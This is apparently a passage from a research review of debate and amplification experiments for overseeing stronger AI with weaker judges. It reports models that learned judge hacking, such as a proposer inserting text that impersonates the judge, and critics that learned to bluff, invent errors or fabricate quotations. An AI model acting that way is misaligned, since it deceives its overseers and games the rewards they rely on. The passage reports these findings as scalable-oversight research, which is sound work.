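Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a company would use it. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of those with pictures. A judge who heard only a single consultant was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices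 but also a few more of the right ones.

Because most choices were right, this tradeoff did not raise overall accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the tasks with a hidden text. It may still be worthwhile for training, because a judge that approves whatever answer the consultant chooses would reinforce the consultant's existing mistakes.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two teams got similar results whenever they ran similar tests. Khan and colleagues had also tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than GPT-4 working alone on nine of ten question sets. When GPT-4 debated before the weaker Claude 2, debate did not improve Claude's answers to general knowledge questions. Their abstract reports the tests in which the story was hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues gave the other tasks equal prominence.

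One reason hiding the text matters so much is that the judge then has more to gain from the debate. In the main test of Khan and colleagues, a judge was right 48% of the time without the story and 92.5% of the time with it, so any true piece of the story could help. A judge who can see a mathematics problem can attempt it without help and ignore the debaters.

The other reason is that software can check a quotation, so the judge knows that a verified passage is real even if it understands nothing else. The judge has no similar tool for a step in a proof, which it can check only by using the ability it lacks. Kenton and colleagues doubted that people supervising a much more capable AI would have such a tool, but Khan and colleagues had already predicted that useful debates would have to rest on some kind of verifiable evidence, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulations.

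Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges had the wrong training, because developers tune models to answer questions directly and judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Khan and colleagues had some evidence for this, as GPT-3.5 became a better judge after they tuned it on 569 examples from the human debates of Michael and colleagues, labelled with the right answers.

### A weak judge and a better critic

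In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to the capability gap with much stronger models, testing debate between a proposer and a critic on programming and logic problems. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics.

The proposer writes a solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, assesses it. Both may then write rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family reads the problem and the full debate, then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. The tests included 976 programming problems, 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another) and more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

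Elasky and colleagues did not score the judges by accuracy, because most solutions were right and a judge could do fairly well by approving everything. They used a score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For right solutions, *P* is the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, and *R* is the share of right solutions that the judge approved. The same formula gives a second score for wrong solutions, using rejections instead of approvals. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, and a perfect judge gets 1. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because the score for wrong solutions is zero.

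| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Solution and proposer's defence (consultancy) | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
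| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.906 after debates and 0.766 after consultancies. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of model pair and task. It gave no reliable gain for the weakest Qwen pair on either task, or for the gpt-oss pair on programming. On the programming and logic problems where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions approved by the judge fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right solutions.

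The results look less impressive when compared with the column for the solution alone. In mathematics, hearing the proposer defend its work made all three judges worse, because they became too willing to agree. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with just the solution and 0.746 after a full debate, so debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy had made the judge worse. Debate improved on the solution alone by a large margin in three rows and by a smaller one in a fourth.

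Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the programming and logic pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. The judge must also be skilled enough to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them, and how much skill this takes depends on the task. To test the second condition, they reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts in the programming and logic tests. After full debates, the judges in the three pairs that gained had checked the claims themselves in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The weakest judges also made basic arithmetic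 mistakes when they checked.

Both conditions held in the three programming and logic pairs with gains, and neither held in the two without, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues called the rule a hypothesis because they had tested so few pairs. The size of the gains also depended on prompt wording. For the stronger Qwen pair on programming, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain in macro-F1 from 14.0 points to 7.3.

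Even the capable judges may not have judged very independently. Where debate helped on programming and logic, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge from the stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers suspected that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

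### A dispute over the metric, and over whether this is debate

In a comment on the update, Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 New York University study, questioned the use of F1. F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly balanced, and consultancy pushes judges towards approval. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who approves a random half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves a random 90% scores about 0.40, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

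Elasky and colleagues agreed that the metric had this problem and calculated how much it mattered. For the stronger Qwen pair on programming, a random guesser with the judge's approval rate would have scored 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, a difference of about 0.01, compared with the 0.14 they had measured. In all five pairings where debate had helped, the gain also remained significant on Youden's J, which gives any random guesser zero.

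Accuracy also rose, but sometimes by much less. On mathematics, the stronger Qwen pair gained 0.155 in macro-F1 but only 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. The reply shows that debate helped in these five cases, though macro-F1 alone makes the improvement look larger than it was.

Michael's second objection, that the 2018 game is zero-sum while this critic may agree with the proposer, is harder to answer. Michael thought this setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant, and argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial game.

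Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was collaborative. They had followed Zachary Kenton's suggestion to let the critic choose its own side, which also makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer. Forcing an AI to attack a solution it considers correct produces criticism that the judge must then recognize as false. Elasky and colleagues proposed still letting the two AIs agree, but adding rewards for training. If the AIs disagree, the winner is rewarded and the loser is penalized. If they agree, both are penalized if they are wrong and get nothing if they are right.

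That last penalty requires a judge who can spot an error that neither debater has mentioned, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. Another commenter pointed out that a critic from the same family as the judge may miss the same errors. The adversarial version at least gives one side a reason to look for errors, though it also gives the other a reason to hide them. Elasky and colleagues planned to train models under both sets of rules.

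Some researchers use "debate" to mean a collaborative method in which several models read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge. Kenton and colleagues cited evidence that on reasoning problems this method does no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers. It also doesn't help a weaker supervisor decide whether the group is right.

### People who start with the wrong belief

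Unlike a judge who knows nothing about a story, supervisors in real cases will often have an opinion to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, covers five experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects that the public knows little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each false statement fitted a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably believe the false statement that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into them, rather than the true statement that it banned supersonic passenger flights.

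Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read one exchange and answered again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the study tested a gap in knowledge and skill between them and the participants.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered about the same statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who talked to a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The numbers of people who changed their minds explain the difference:

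| | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Consultants changed people's minds about equally often in both directions, as one would expect of skilled advocates assigned to either side. Participants' confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The gain from debate was real but modest. People who began with the broader misconception improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most were still wrong. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group. Their final accuracies differed by only nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small. The researchers also asked about a different statement on the same subject to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

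Combining people's votes helped a little more. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident votes. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The model judges did not show the same pattern. After debates, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly. The proprietary models probably had the relevant facts in their training data, so they could learn less from a debate and lose more accuracy if the liar was persuasive.

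The researchers also instructed some models to hold the misconception. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. The researchers noted that the instructions may have caused the drop, since they told the model both to keep to its assigned perspective and to abandon it for a good enough reason.

These results fit earlier evidence that debate works best when the judge is less capable than the debaters but can still follow them. The researchers suggested this interpretation but called it tentative, because they had not varied the gap in ability in a controlled way. People also differ from weaker models in more than ability. The study at least shows that model judges are a poor substitute for human judges, although most experiments use model judges because they are cheaper.

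### What these experiments cannot show about training

Inference-time experiments test debaters before they are trained on the judge's verdicts, and good results could get worse with that training. The debaters in these studies had already been through training that encourages honesty, so they may have been poor liars. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, especially on general knowledge and mathematics questions, and that better prompts did not fix this. They chose the story questions partly because debaters conceded less often on them. Concessions make a judge look accurate, but training on the verdicts would reward debaters for not conceding.

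Training could also lead to judge hacking. People misjudged 12% of the debates in Khan and colleagues' main test, and a model rewarded for winning could learn to cause such mistakes, for instance by using ambiguous wording whenever a question allows it. Some researchers have tried to imitate the effect of this training by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, but this only selects from arguments the model would already write, while reinforcement learning can produce new ones.

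Poor results at inference time could also improve with training. Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues all found that extra rounds did not help the judge. But the 2018 design includes later rounds partly to discourage lying, because the opponent can expose the lie, and debaters that never learn from the outcome cannot adjust to that threat. Kenton and colleagues thought that trained models might make better use of the extra rounds to rebut their opponents. Elasky and colleagues likewise limited their finding about rebuttals to verdicts at test time, and warned that training a model on more accurate verdicts would not guarantee that it improved.

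According to Kenton and colleagues, a full test would require researchers to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts and see the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task itself improve together during training.

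## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training AI systems, so testing their proposal means training a model on the judge's verdicts and seeing whether it becomes more truthful. The experiments in the previous section measured how often a judge was right after reading a debate. A training experiment should also measure how often the model's opening answer is right, since users will see only that answer.

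Training can make a model more accurate even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as correct answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average. A judge that is accurate at first can become unreliable during training, because the model adapts to whatever the judge accepts.

### One training step

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. (Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 study of untrained debates. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF, except that a model does the judging.) One model plays both debaters, with a different prompt for each role:

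1. The proposer reads the problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model that never learns, reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
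5. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write responses like the ones that earned the most.

To find which responses to reward, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and has the model write several versions of that turn. It then continues the debate from each version to a verdict. For example, if the chosen turn is the proposer's, one solution might get seven votes while another, with an arithmetic slip that the critic points out, gets two. Training then shifts the model towards solutions like the first. About half the examples train the proposer and half train the critic.

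The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure progress. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that they keep only the proposer's first response for use. The critic's arguments and any rebuttals are there to make the reward more accurate.

### How a model learns to fool its judge

Every judge makes some systematic mistakes. It might trust a confident tone or prefer longer answers. A response that benefits from such a mistake earns a higher reward, so the model learns to write more responses like it. This is called judge hacking. Its typical sign is that the reward keeps rising while the model's accuracy rises at first and then falls.

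When Kenton and colleagues trained the model with a judge but no critic, the proposer began inserting passages into its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such passages 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

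When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model's ability to convince the judge still carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. The researchers suggested that a trick that exploits one weakness in a judge may work on every problem, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something prevents it. They also worry that a coding agent that earns rewards by altering the tests it was supposed to pass may also learn to act as if the ends justify the means.

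In a debate, the proposer can hack the judge into accepting wrong answers, and the critic can hack it into rejecting right ones. A hacking critic does not always ruin the training signal, because the proposer learns from differences in reward between solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a bluffing critic cuts these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still get a higher reward on average than wrong ones. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, however, all solutions get the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. Researchers ran into versions of both situations in 2026.

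### Learning to argue about hidden stories

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, but it trained the judge on correct answers at the same time, so its results did not show what the debaters alone contributed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the QuALITY stories, which only the debaters could read, and assigned one debater the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each debater spoke twice.

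The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that the team had first tuned on transcripts of earlier debates. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts, because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The judge's stated confidence served as the reward, so the team wanted it to be reliable.

During training, a debater wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate branched to continue from each. The team scored each version by the judge's average confidence at the end of the branches that followed it. The model learned to prefer the higher-scoring version in each pair, with a stronger preference when the scores were further apart. The team repeated the process twice, adding 7,512 pairs each time.

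Training raised the debater model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 questions held out of training, the judge was also about four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with untrained ones (p < 10⁻⁶). After consultants were trained in the same way, the judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but it became no better at telling when they were right.

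Arnesen and colleagues then asked why debate did better, using two new forms of consultancy:

| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over stages of training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage came from letting the judge hear the case for both answers. Debate was only two points ahead of a pair of consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues therefore found little evidence that refutation mattered, although it is central to the 2018 argument for debate.

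Having an opponent may still have changed what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The team also tested both with GPT-4o as the judge, which neither had trained against. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

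This study covers only part of the 2018 proposal. The debaters did not choose their answers, so training could make them better advocates but not make their answers more accurate. The judge also gained just from seeing more of the hidden story, as in earlier experiments with quotations.

### A critic that learned to bluff

In 2026, a team at MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research, let the model choose what to defend. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem and a critic assessed the solution. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The judge saw everything except their private reasoning, so the experiment tested a gap in capability between the two models and the judge.

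The team compared two forms of debate with two ways of training a proposer alone. They expected consultancy, in which the judge set the reward without hearing a critic, to give the worst results, and training on the correct answers to give the best. Proposers trained with either form of debate were more accurate on new problems than those trained by consultancy and less accurate than those trained on the correct answers. When a copy of the debater model served as judge, the four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

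In the longer form of debate, where the critic spoke last, the critic learned to call nearly every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then condemned the solution in its final turn. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The proposer kept improving anyway, presumably because correct solutions still did somewhat better than wrong ones.

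The MATS team blamed the rules more than the models. The critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. It also spoke last, which had been an advantage in the 2018 digit game too. Possible remedies include penalising a critic when the proposer shows that its objection is false, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The team was unsure whether such changes would produce a sound game or just expose subtler tricks.

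The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence, because it comes from a single random seed and the team had spent more effort on prompts for debate than for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the MATS team artificially weakened the model by limiting its written reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

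### The Google DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues chose problems that left room for improvement. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a solution and a critique | 74.7% |
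| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on a model's judgement and training on the truth, a gain of only 2.1 points. The estimate comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with correct answers, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warned that this was overconfident because several attempts at the same problem are not independent.

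Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training went on, while with debate it levelled off and stayed high for much longer. A method that holds its peak is safer because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training. Part of this difference may reflect slower learning, though. Debate needed a quarter of the learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Both would also tend to delay hacking.

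Adding a critic made the judge less susceptible to the proposer's tricks. The proposer stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority.

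The researchers got these results only after limiting the critic's visible text. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge preferred long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, even with private reasoning left unlimited. Kenton and colleagues concluded that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. The limits have a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

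The value of a longer debate depended on the judge. When the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal from the proposer kept the verdicts more accurate and improved the model's final accuracy. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no further benefit. This qualifies the finding from untrained debaters that extra rounds do not help. With the weakened judge, however, the critic made up quotations, and the proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

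### Does the critic have to learn?

The critic is a second learner, which makes training slower and less stable. A fixed critic, which receives instructions but never learns, would be simpler. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 by choosing among many responses that an existing model had already written, which imitates the effect of training without training any models.

For each problem, the group's debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, served as judge and gave the probability that each solution was right after reading each critique. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer always drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one that the judge liked best. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom out of *N*, the chance of choosing it is

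$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws beats this solution, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Raising *n* is therefore similar to training the proposer harder. The researchers applied the same calculation to the critic in reverse, favouring the critiques that did the most damage to each solution.

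The test covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs. Selecting solutions with the judge alone sometimes lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking on a small scale. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect in the programming and proof problems and generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Strengthening the critic by selecting its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the strongest rebuttals also made no difference.

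In a follow-up analysis in the comments, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of the same solution improved accuracy a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from several independent assessments of a solution, and little from the contest between two players.

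Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In early runs with fixed critics, training did no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse, so they considered it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Neither result is conclusive. The DeepMind comparison was preliminary, and its fixed critics were existing models that may have differed from the trained critic in other ways. Arcadia's method could not detect small gains. Arcadia's critic also had to write without reasoning first, so it often raised false objections before finding a real one, and the judge stopped relying on it.

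The two findings may also describe different stages of training. Arcadia's proposer only chose among answers that an untrained model would write for a single problem, so it could not discover a trick on one problem and use it on others, as DeepMind's proposer did when it impersonated the judge. A fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns what gets past it, and Arcadia suggested that training the critic might start to help at that point. Testing this would require long runs from the same starting model, one against a fixed critic and one against a learning critic. The MATS project had no fixed-critic run.

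### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that nobody in the 2018 game earned a reward for fooling the judge. In the games at MATS and DeepMind, however, when the proposer's solution was right, the critic could earn more only by persuading the judge that it was wrong.

In some DeepMind runs, rewards overrode the instructions in the models' prompts. A critic told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. A proposer told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a proposer with normal instructions. The team called this a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model has acquired through training.

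Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's first response is correct. They compare such a critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. One of their experiments supports this view. When they weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in an ordinary debate. They were still not satisfied with the critic's false objections, but limiting these may also suppress real ones.

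The MATS team agreed that a dishonest critic might be acceptable if only the solutions matter, but thought the critic's bluffing might be their most important finding. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, which would avoid the problem, though Julian Michael has objected to that design.

Another concern is that DeepMind uses the same network as proposer and critic, so the training that makes it a truthful proposer also rewards it for bluffing as a critic. It is unknown whether the network would also learn to bluff outside debates. Kenton and colleagues left the effect of debate training on deception to later work.

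### How the results compare with the theory

Irving and colleagues hoped that training would make both debaters honest. In the 2026 runs, the proposer became more accurate but the critic did not become honest. The theorems for prover-estimator debate guarantee correct answers only from the prover.

Training was more stable than Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. To check whether players were forgetting old skills and relearning them in cycles, Kenton and colleagues had each player debate slightly older and newer versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%. After that, win rates were fairly steady, with no sign of cycles. But the model's accuracy stayed below what it could reach by training on correct answers, and the researchers don't know why.

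One cause may be that it is hard to convince a weak judge of the truth. The team fixed the proposer's solutions and trained the critic using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. The central claim in 2018 was that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but here the model struggled to refute false solutions even though it could recognise them.

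The rules may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after a critic exposes the fault, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the theory, a debate instead narrows down to a claim that the judge can check. None of the 2026 runs at MATS or DeepMind broke arguments down in this way, so they did not test whether obfuscated arguments appear.

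Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. A stronger model checked the subclaims at the end of each debate. The theory recommends updating the estimator more often than the prover, so they updated it five times for each prover update. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward remained near or below zero and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's.

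Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives that theory describes and what reinforcement learning can teach, not as a refutation of the theory. The experiment provides little evidence about the theory or about what reinforcement learning can teach. In the debate transcript they published, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% for almost everything. The prover could not split up an argument and hardly changed during training, so its behavior does not show where training would lead a capable prover. The more general concern of Lechner and colleagues still stands, because proving that a debate can certify an answer does not show how a model would learn to give that answer.

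### Problems with answers to check

Every task in these training studies had a known answer: stories with official answers, competition mathematics, programs, puzzles and formal proofs. Arcadia reasoned that a method that fails on such tasks would almost certainly fail on tasks that are harder to check. Success on them is weaker evidence about how a method would do on the harder tasks. On a mathematics problem, a critic can often point to a specific wrong step. On a research plan or a question of values, Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a merely plausible argument.

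Some safeguards against debaters exploiting judges do not require knowing the correct answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes preventing this exploitation as an open problem and suggests using several different judges. Arnesen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to help, since the tricks their consultants learned worked less well on another judge. To measure progress on tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and checking the results with a much stronger model kept out of training. That would catch tricks that fool only a weak judge, but not tricks that also fool the stronger model.

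## Tests of iterated amplification, with people and with language models

Researchers have tested amplification less than debate, and usually only in part. In the full method, a person guides the splitting of a question into smaller ones, researchers train a model on the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The 2018 experiments on toy tasks included all of these steps, but used a short program in place of the person. Most later projects used real people or real questions but left out the training.

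### Reading questions in ninety-second pieces

Ought, which used teams of people to mimic amplification, wanted to know whether people can answer hard questions when each works on a small piece without knowing the whole problem. By July 2018, Ought (2018) had written two software prototypes. One, Mosaic, gave each participant a "workspace" with a single question. The participant could answer it or write subquestions, which the software passed on to others without the rest of the problem. At the end of the year, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. All but one session used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and most sessions allowed about 90 seconds per workspace.

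Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could solve many or all of them with more time. The time limit also made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. To save time, it added "oracles", people with the full text who directly answered any subquestion that a group could obviously have split up, so that participants could work on the ones where this was in doubt.

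Ought called the trials exploratory and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Amplification needs groups that can do things their members can't, but one person can answer an SAT question alone, so even complete success would have been weak evidence for amplification.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay experiment based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one.

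The volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. One player recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, so reading the notes took the whole turn. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. On one problem, a chain of 41 players made substantial progress but never found a one-line bug, which would have been hard to spot in a ten-minute turn.

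Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, though they had not compared the two rigorously. The 48 hours were spread over 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, so many relays stopped before they had used as much time as a slow player working alone. In a later discussion, Goldhaber said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

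The relay also differs from amplification in that every player saw the whole problem and had to understand it again from the notes, whereas a copy of the model answers one subquestion and needs only the context in that question.

### Dividing the checking instead of the work

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting up any interesting task had required enormous trees of subquestions. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. And if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that skill from small steps.

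In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the review and proposed different answers, one honestly and one to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new trial, in which another judge chose between the experts' two replies, and so on until a judge could choose without asking anything. As in many debate experiments, nobody could misquote the text.

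Ought reported that it had not yet shown the approach to work reliably. It had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but participants mostly found tricks that worked only with these rules and these reviews. The trees of subquestions were also still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought's remedy was to have both experts agree on one path through the tree and concede the rest. Debate also reduces the work by following a single path, so the test of amplification now closely resembled debate.

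For its last trial of this kind, Ought (2020) had its staff plan the structure in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined them. Judges saw one step at a time, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and said how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

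| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

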